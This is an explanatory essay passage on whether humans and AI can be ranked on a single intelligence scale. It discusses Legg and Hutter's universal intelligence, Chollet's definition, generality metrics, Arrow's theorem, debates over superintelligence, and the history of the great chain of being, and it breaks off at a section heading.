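The ADeLe Team suggests that the same abilities may exist in humans, animals and machines, but all 15 of its test-takers were language models. Researchers could test this by giving the rated questions to people too, and checking whether each question is equally hard for a person and a model with the same ability levels. The difficulty may differ, since *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that the extent varies widely between subjects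 and tests. If the questions did prove equally hard for both, the ability profiles would provide a partial order of people and AI systems, in which one ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one.

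## Formal definitions of intelligence for any possible agent

The General Scales method still depends on a list of abilities that people chose. Some researchers have tried to avoid such choices by defining intelligence mathematically for any agent, meaning anything that acts and gets feedback, such as a person, a crow or a program nobody has written yet. If such a definition worked, it would, at least in principle, rank humans and AI in a single order.

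### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt is by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare definitions from psychology and conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this sentence into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

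Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they weren't and change its guess.

*V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which is at most 1. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

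There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

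The equation gives every agent one number, so any two can be compared. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest because it considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

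Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They point out that much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can check by calculating exact scores, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

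### How the language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Suppose that there are just two environments, and that their complexities are 1 and 3 in one language and 3 and 1 in another:

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 1 and 3 | Score with complexities 3 and 1 |
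|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

In the first language the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so P scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/8, or 0.475, and beats Q. In the second language the weights swap and Q wins. Each agent leads by 0.6 in one of the two environments, so the agent that does better in the environment with the shorter description wins.

Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. They expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor, as long as both languages were simple. But a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, and in the example above two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

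*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. If an agent's first move is to go left, we can describe an environment in which going left brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first move brings the maximum reward forever. We can then choose a language that gives this environment 99 percent of the total weight. The agent scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. The same method works against AIXI. And for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language gives it almost the highest possible score.

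Leike and Hutter call these contrived languages unnatural. To rule them out, we would need to define what makes a language natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition. We could require a short translation to and from some standard language, but then the ranking would depend on the choice of standard.

Leike and Hutter proved that ranking agents by dominance alone, which would avoid the need for weights, also fails. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. So across all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. Dominance can rank agents only over a narrower set of tasks that leaves out environments built to make a particular agent fail.

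### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided neither looks in the same place twice. For example, suppose each of three boxes in a row either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Anna opens the left and middle boxes, and Ben opens the two at the ends. Each finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. Carla chooses her second box after seeing what is in the first, and she also succeeds in six.

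Now suppose coins tend to cluster, so the middle box never differs from both of its neighbours. This rules out two arrangements. Of the six that remain, Ben finds a coin in five and Anna in only four, because boxes that are far apart give more information when neighbours are alike.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on a world with regularities. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, while our universe has particular laws of physics and doesn't present us with every problem equally often. Legg and Hutter similarly answer critics who use the theorem against them by pointing out that their measure gives simple environments more weight. One mind can be better than another on average in our world, but only relative to some assumption about which problems come up.

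### Chollet's definition

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues that skill isn't intelligence. With unlimited practice data, even a program that just looks up the most similar situation it has seen before could play any video game well. Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". The definition has four main components:

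- The scope is the set of tasks that matter, along with how much each one matters.
- Priors are how much of the information needed to solve a task the learner has before it starts.
- Experience is how much new and relevant information it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is still missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

To see what generalisation difficulty means, suppose a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails, and the learner needs more than a summary of its training. Generalisation difficulty is zero if the rule that worked in training always works in the test.

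In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a learner's intelligence is the average over the scope. Chollet recommends comparing learners at a level of skill that both can reach. Suppose that R and S both reach a good amateur standard at a game. The value and skill terms are both 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both learners have priors of 0.2. R needed experience of 0.2 and S needed 1.8. R then scores 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25, while S scores 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. If S goes on practising and becomes a far better player than R, S ranks higher on skill, but R is still five times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

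Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's can put the same machine at opposite ends of the ranking. One example is a gigantic table that lists a good action for every situation that could arise in a huge range of environments. Legg and Hutter would count it as extremely intelligent because it succeeds, and they say they don't care how. Chollet would say it has almost no intelligence, because its designers put in all the solutions and it learned nothing. Legg and Hutter's definition is more useful for judging what a machine can do today, and Chollet's for judging how it will cope with something new.

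Chollet explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale, and doesn't claim to have found one himself. He thinks we can compare two minds only on tasks that both can learn, and that the choice of tasks is subjective. His formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and he accepts that measuring priors in full would usually be impractical. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that they may measure a talent for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This distinction matters more now that AI scores so highly on them.

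### Measuring generality separately

A mind can be general without being very capable, like an assistant that can do a wide range of things as long as they are simple. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give generality and capability separate measures. They start with a curve, ψ(*h*), that shows what share of the problems at each difficulty *h* an agent solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

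Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*

Generality depends on how close the curve is to a single step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and failure at everything beyond it. They measure the departure from a step as the spread,

*S* = √(2∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

and define generality as 1/*S*. Suppose one agent solves every problem up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, and another solves half of the problems at every difficulty up to 8. Both have a capability of 4. The first has a spread of √(16 − 16), or 0, so its generality is infinite. The second has a spread of √(32 − 16), or 4, so its generality is 0.25.

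If every agent were perfectly general and the same problems were hard for all of them, the more capable of any two agents could solve everything the other could. Agents could then be ranked exactly on a single scale, with one number describing what each could do.

Real minds don't meet the first condition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed how well 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters, such as *a, d, g, j*, where the next letter is *m*. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that kind but failed at easy ones of other kinds. On a different test, however, a group of simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and higher generality.

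The second condition is also doubtful, because the results depend on how researchers measure difficulty, a bit as the results of Legg and Hutter's measure depend on the choice of language. When Hernández-Orallo's team compared 419 programs that identify species of iris, a neural network was the most capable on one measure of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method was on another. Also, a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a machine.

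Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They argue that we can evaluate a model without assuming that it has some underlying property called intelligence, or that a fixed set of tasks will always be representative. The evaluation should focus on how broadly and reliably the model performs. An average score isn't enough to show this, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. An evaluation should therefore also show how success changes as tasks get harder, as Hernández-Orallo's curve does. Dhar and colleagues point out that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores aren't always the ones that users prefer. They also argue that testing on several related tasks gives tighter guarantees about performance on new ones, about four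 times as tight with 16 tasks as with one.

This is sensible advice for someone choosing an AI system, but it doesn't remove the problem of weights. A hospital and a law firm face different tasks, so the same two models could rank differently for each. Dhar and colleagues also use a different formula for spread from the one in the 2021 paper they cite, and theirs gives odd results. An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 8 has a generality of 0.15, lower than the 0.22 of an agent that solves only half of them.

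### Combining many rankings into one

Any overall ranking needs a rule for combining results on different tasks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if the results are only rankings, no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow was thinking of voters ranking candidates, but we can treat each task as a voter and each mind as a candidate. The conditions are then as follows:

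- The rule gives a linear order (possibly with ties) whatever the rankings on the tasks are.
- If one mind beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two minds depends only on which of them does better on each task, and not on how any third mind does.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.

With three or more minds, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Ranking minds by who wins on most tasks breaks the first, because X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X. Another natural rule gives two points for first place on a task, one for second and none for third. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z on three tasks and Y, Z, X on two others. Y then gets 7 points and X gets 6. If Z gets worse at the last two tasks and falls to third on both, X moves up to second and finishes with 8 points to Y's 7. X now ranks above Y although neither has changed, which breaks the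 third condition. Under this rule, the order of two AI models could change whenever a company released a third.

Scores that measure how much better one agent does than another, as well as which does better, can avoid Arrow's result, but only if they are comparable across tasks. If we know how many points on one task equal a point on another, we can add up the scores and satisfy every condition, provided that "does better" in the third condition includes by how much. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that interval scales alone aren't enough, because Arrow's result still holds if we can't convert points on one task into points on another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that scores on different tasks are almost never comparable in this way. It isn't clear why 75 percent on one task should equal 75 percent on another.

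If the scores are on ratio scales, another solution is to multiply them. If we measure typing speed in words per hour instead of words per minute, everyone's product becomes 60 times as large and the order stays the same. But we still have to choose weights. If the rewards of agents P and Q were on ratio scales, their products would be 0.18 and 0.24, so Q would rank higher. If we counted the first environment twice by squaring the reward there, the products would be 0.162 and 0.072, and P would rank higher.

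Legg and Hutter can add up rewards because they put them all on one scale from 0 to 1, and Chollet can average over tasks because the value term sets how much each task counts relative to the others. Arrow's theorem also matters less when agents rank in a similar order on most tasks. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so most sensible rules for combining scores will rank them similarly. Humans and AI differ much more in which tasks are easy for them, so the choice of rule matters more when comparing them.

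### LeCun, Hassabis and the generality of human minds

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He said we are terrible at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

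Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In theory, they can therefore learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

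LeCun and Hassabis can both be largely right, because LeCun was talking about what people can do with the brains they have, and Hassabis about what a system like the brain could learn with unlimited resources. But Hassabis's sense of "general" is of little use for ranking minds, because if brains are computable, a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could simulate one and would be just as general.

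LeCun's side has an argument with a similar weakness. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers Hassabis by pointing out that people can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. This is true of every finite system, so it doesn't show that humans are especially specialised. Just writing down an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for strings of 60 bits takes 2^60 bits, more than a billion billion. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless lists of answers, and a mind loses little by being unable to learn them.

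Tasks that do have a pattern provide better evidence for LeCun's view. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. The two problems look almost the same, but only the first resembles something our ancestors needed to do.

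Chess is weaker evidence that human intelligence isn't general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because computers are so much better. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, this shows a limit on human capability, not a lack of generality. A mind that solves everything up to difficulty 4 is perfectly general even if other minds solve much harder problems. Hassabis replied that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence of breadth, which is what most people mean by "general".

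Chollet's view is somewhere between the two. He treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some scope. Goldfeder and colleagues object that being general "in a limited sense" is a contradiction, but the word is ordinarily used that way. A general hospital, for example, is called general because it treats many kinds of conditions, although it treats only humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system with it could learn to surpass humans at anything important humans can do, and could also do useful things humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a good reason not to aim for a perfect score,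 but imperfect scores can still rank agents. A system also needn't divide its energy evenly, since the definition gives simple environments most of the weight and one skill can help in many of them.

Their own standard doesn't require a single scale. Like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, it requires the machine to come out ahead on every listed task, though here it may learn the tasks first. Someone has to choose the important tasks, but not decide how to weigh a gain on one against a loss on another. The standard doesn't rank two systems that both fall short of it, since one might learn languages faster and the other games.

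### Realists and pluralists

The three researchers who proposed replacing intelligence with generality have also tried to explain why people interpret the evidence so differently. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of body and environment, with no common standard for comparing them. When larger models improve on many benchmarks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only that the models have become better at those benchmarks.

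Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of a desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has gone and in which directions. Landmarks would be a better guide in a forest, where the ant would have to go round obstacles. Realists can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. Pluralists reply that route planning is our description of what the ant does, and that the ant has no such problem.

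Oldenburg and colleagues present the two views as the ends of a spectrum, and many researchers don't fit neatly at either end. For example, they use Chollet's work to illustrate realism because it offers a general test of intelligence, but Chollet rejects a single absolute scale. People can also disagree about whether intelligence is one process while agreeing about who does better at a task. If a person and an ant both had to walk home across a featureless desert without instruments, we could see which got closer, whether or not they navigated the same way.

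Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every way of coping with an environment counts as a kind of intelligence, and no common standard applies, then every species that has survived is intelligent in its own way, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes a chimpanzee from a slime mould. A pluralist can still say that chimpanzees use tools and slime moulds don't, which for many purposes is more informative than saying that chimpanzees are smarter.

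## Arguments over whether "smarter than humans" needs a scale

Some critics think intelligence has so many dimensions that it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans. The best-known statement of this view is *The AI Cargo Cult*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017). Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He suggests thinking of AI as alien instead, because machines may think in ways that no animal does, just as aeroplanes fly in a way that no animal does.

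Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything people do better than they do it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. We know what would refute the prediction, and a machine that refuted it would surely deserve to be called smarter than us. Kelly's language is also looser than the thesis. In the essay, Kelly calls Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates some of the smartest people alive and imagines physicists "1,000 times smarter" than today's.

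Kelly bases the prediction on the engineering rule that an all-purpose machine can't do each job as well as a specialised one. Even if this is true, an all-purpose machine needs to beat only humans, not every specialised machine. A van is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it beats a donkey cart at both.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks superintelligence is possible but doubts that AI must pass through a humanlike stage to reach it. Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems". They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make things up and tell users what they want to hear more than most adults do. To make a chatbot match a normal human, developers would have to remove its superhuman abilities as well as fix its faults, and they have no reason to do that.

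Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tasks. An AI starts at 20 on both, climbs to 90 on the first, and only then climbs to 60 on the second. It goes from worse at both tasks to better at both without ever equaling the person on both at once. If the tasks are weighted equally, the AI's total overtakes the person's when its first score reaches 80. If the second task has nine-tenths of the weight, this happens only when its second score reaches about 46. Once that score reaches 50, the AI matches the person on the second task and beats them on the first, so it is ahead under any positive weights. The date of "human-level AI" can therefore depend on the weights, even when the date at which the AI is at least as good at every task does not.

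Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's work but go further, rejecting the idea of an overall human level. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments by using information.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no uniquely correct way to sort goals and environments into types, or to weight the types.
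4. A single scale of general intelligence needs some such sorting and weighting.
5. Any single scale of general intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

How we sort tasks into types matters as much as how we weight them. Suppose a machine beats a person at chess and Go but is worse at conversation. The result is a draw if we count board games as one type of task, but the machine wins two to one if we count chess and Go separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, and point out that there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result.

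This is a strong argument against a single correct scale, and the formal results on weighting support it. But all the plausible scales might agree about some pairs of minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If we can compare narrowness without a single correct scale, we can also say that a person is more intelligent than a hamster without one.

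Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between familiar intelligence, which works as ours does, and strange intelligence, which doesn't. The difference is one of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest we have met. They warn against judging a strange mind by a single mistake. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still be very good at recognising objects, just as people who fall for optical illusions can still see well.

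They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from us. That doesn't follow from the argument about scales, since a mind with uneven abilities can still be better than people at everything.

### Centre fielders and supersized machines

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten answers Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder however we weight the skills. "Better than Felten" is therefore meaningful, even though two major-league players may be hard to rank if one throws better and the other hits better.

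One reader objected that we know the skills of a centre fielder much better than we know the components of intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who claims that a machine is better than humans in every component, because humans might be better in one that nobody has listed. It is less of a problem for a claim about a stated list of tasks, since we can test who does better at a task without knowing which abilities it uses.

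Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' joke with seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In one, they argue that "human-level largeness" could mean human height, weight, volume, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since nobody has said which, they conclude, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. They grant in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions".

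Size has several dimensions, which can make things hard to compare. A fishing rod is longer than a person but much lighter. A container ship, however, is larger than a person on every ordinary measure, so we can call it larger without choosing one. This counts against the argument that having many dimensions makes a comparison meaningless, but it doesn't show that AI will surpass humans on every measure, as the ship does, rather than only on some, as the fishing rod does. Geometry also links the measures of size, since doubling every length of a solid object multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. No known law links mental abilities so tightly.

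AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the comparison with size and defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer find anything that AI does worse than humans. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replies that however skilled AI becomes, it will probably still do some things that look incredibly dumb to us. He expects AI systems to learn to avoid what they are bad at, as people learn to turn on the light in a dark room, but he thinks they won't always succeed when they attempt something big. If he is right, AI might never meet the newsletter's standard, but its remaining weaknesses might rarely matter.

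### Superintelligence as near-dominance

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Because the mind must be ahead in nearly every domain, the definition doesn't need a unit that different domains share. We can judge chess by games won and translation by mistakes made, without deciding how many wins are worth one good translation. We only need some idea of what counts as a large lead within each domain.

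A large lead over humans isn't always possible. Even the cleverest player can't beat a careful one at noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Superintelligent* therefore requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that doing better is impossible.

Bostrom has worded the definition of superintelligence in several ways. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* uses "practically every field", and his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) refers to every "significant" domain. A version that Wilks quotes, and that Bostrom concedes is vague, refers only to "many very general cognitive domains". That version is much weaker, because two minds could each be far ahead of the other in many domains, and each would then be superintelligent compared with the other. *From AGI to ASI*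 (2026) returns to a broad definition, with "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity".

The word "virtually" makes the standard easier to meet, but whether a machine meets it again depends on how we count domains. Suppose a machine is far ahead of people in 98 of 100 domains, and one of the other two is manual work. If we split manual work into 50 trades, the machine is ahead in 98 of 149 domains, or about 66 percent. Strict dominance over the most finely divided list avoids this problem, because a machine that leads in every trade also leads in manual work as a whole.

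The words "of interest" are necessary because no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, but they also make the standard depend on what people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to such standards as anthropocentric, and point out that humans can't detect electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. This is a good objection to using human interests to rank dolphins or octopuses, but a weaker one to the claim that a machine is smarter than humans. People tend to care about things they are good at, so a list of human interests is biased against the machine and makes it harder for the machine to come out ahead.

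People can also change the list to suit the result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people once saw chess as a pinnacle of the human intellect, and stopped when machines mastered it. An AI enthusiast could just as easily stop valuing whatever machines still can't do. To make the claim testable, someone has to settle on the list before seeing the scores.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, but one kind of mind he calls superintelligent may not fit that definition. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, but needn't be better at the tasks humans can do. It would fit the definition only if the tasks humans can't do made up nearly all the domains of interest.

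### Winning as a basis for ranking

We could try to avoid lists of tasks by letting minds compete directly and ranking whoever usually wins above whoever usually loses. The trouble is that "usually beats" can run in a circle, even when the contest is as simple as rolling the higher number. Take three dice, with each number on two faces:

| Die | Faces | Average roll | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|---|
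| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A |

When A plays B, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A wins five of them, three with a 9, which beats anything B rolls, and two with a 2 or a 4 when B rolls a 1. B also beats C in five pairs out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine.

Wins in Go can also run in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting it to lose a large ring of stones. KataGo beats human professionals, but a human amateur beat their program. Other researchers had argued that such circular results become rarer as players get better.

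Human experts also learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo consistently. Whether KataGo was better than humans at Go therefore depended on which humans it played. A rating system that combines results against many opponents would give a linear order, but the order would depend on the mix of opponents. In a pool made up almost entirely of copies of die A, for example, C would rank first.

Near-dominance is much less likely to form a circle. Suppose each mind in a circle beats the next on at least 98 percent of tasks. Scores on a single task can't form a circle, so on every task at least one mind must fail to beat the next. Since each mind fails on at most 2 percent of the tasks, the circle must contain at least 50 minds. In a circle of three, some mind must beat the next on no more than two-thirds of the tasks.

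### Power and intelligence

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that Kelly's point is no reason to stop worrying about AI. Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's argument humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because we let them. The claim about memory is doubtful, since people who practised matched the chimpanzee Ayumu, but Russell's argument would work with any task at which chimpanzees did better.

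*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar position. It says that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity, but that there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that human intelligence "put us on the moon". There is certainly a gap in what the two species have achieved, but the moon landings are better evidence of what humans can do together than of how much more intelligent one human is than one chimpanzee. They took many thousands of people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, and nobody who grew up alone in a forest could have built a rocket.

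Both replies are more convincing about power than about intelligence. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, separates the two with a toy model. It gives each mind a level of social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100, and multiplies the three levels to get the mind's power. Minds with levels of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. None of these minds equals or exceeds another in all three kinds of intelligence, but the most lopsided is the most powerful. A mind at (20, 20, 20) would have a power of 8,000, although its levels add up to 60, compared with 110 for the most lopsided mind.

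Power also depends on things outside the mind, such as money, allies, weapons and legal authority. Generals can command soldiers who are cleverer than they are. Kelly makes a related point that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. The book's website also concedes that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. We therefore don't need to rank AI and humans by intelligence before asking whether AI could overpower humans, and its ability to do so wouldn't by itself show that it was smarter.

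### What we can say without a scale

Without a single scale, we can say that an AI is better than people at proving theorems, or at every task on a stated list. We can say that it is better at nearly everything that matters if we explain how we count and what matters to whom. We can even say that it is smarter overall if every plausible weighting of the tasks puts it ahead. When the weightings disagree, it is more informative to name the task.

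We can't say how much more intelligent one mind is than another overall. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the prediction that self-improving AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". He mainly objects to its assumptions about growth, but the prediction also needs a ratio scale, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Even strict dominance wouldn't provide such a scale, since it shows only which mind is ahead.

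"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning comparable to "twice as fast", because speed has a ratio scale and intelligence does not. If a machine takes at most half as long as a person on every task in a list, it is at least twice as fast on any weighted mix of those tasks.

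## How rankings of minds have been used, from the chain of being to IQ testing

Europeans ranked minds long before intelligence tests existed. Their ranking was part of the great chain of being, which ordered everything that exists, from bare matter through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God. Most educated Europeans accepted it from the Middle Ages until the late eighteenth century. Some used it to argue about who should rule and who should obey, and later writers drew similar conclusions from skulls and IQ tests.

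### The chain of being

The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy (1936), in *The Great Chain of Being*, traces the idea to three principles:

- Plenitude means that every kind of thing that could exist does exist.
- Continuity means that neighbouring kinds shade into one another, with no gaps between them.
- Gradation means that all kinds form a single order from the least perfect to the most perfect.

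Plenitude comes from Plato, who reasoned that a perfectly good creator wouldn't deny existence to anything that could exist. Continuity follows from plenitude, since a gap between two kinds would mean that a possible kind was missing. Gradation doesn't follow from either. Colours, for example, shade into one another without gaps but don't form a single line from worst to best.

Aristotle suggested rankings of living things that later writers built on, but he did not believe in a single ladder himself. He saw that one animal could be superior to another in one respect and inferior in a different one, so animals formed at most a partial order. One of his rankings placed animals in eleven grades by how developed their young are at birth, with humans at the top. Another ranked living things by the powers of their souls. Plants can feed themselves, animals can also perceive, and humans can also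 reason. Each level has all the powers of the level below and one more, so this ranking is a case of dominance.

In the third century Plotinus, the founder of Neoplatonism, combined these ideas into one system. He taught that everything flows from a perfect source, which produces lower and lower things until every possible kind exists. He also treated every difference in kind as a difference in excellence, which turned the partial order into a line. He compared people who complained about the lower ranks to theatregoers who object that a tragedy contains slaves and peasants as well as heroes.

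The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas ranked the human soul lowest among intellectual beings, below the angels, who grasp at once what humans have to work out step by step. But he thought variety was itself good, so a world with more minds of the highest kind was not always better. He wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, an angel and a stone together are better than two angels.

Belief in higher minds made many later writers humble. John Locke thought that there were far more species above us than below. Alexander Pope imagined superior beings showing off Isaac Newton as we might show off an ape. The young Immanuel Kant placed such beings on planets far from the sun. These planets get less heat, so he reasoned that their inhabitants must consist of lighter and finer matter and think more clearly, and that the people of Jupiter and Saturn would look down on Newton too. The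 English politician Soame Jenyns wrote that, on the scale of the universe, our superiority over animals is like the difference in climate between the top and bottom of a sheet of paper. Bostrom's picture, in which the village idiot and Ed Witten are close together on a long line, has eighteenth-century forerunners, though they argued from the completeness of creation and Bostrom argues from brains and evolution.

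The Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet tried to work out the chain of being in detail, placing eels above water snakes, tube worms above moths and stones above salts. He was so sure the chain had no gaps that he considered species mere names, and when a freshwater polyp seemed to link plants and animals, he expected naturalists to find the other missing links. He later came to think that after some future catastrophe every creature would rise again in a better form, and that there might then be a Newton among the monkeys or the elephants.

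### Darwin's tree

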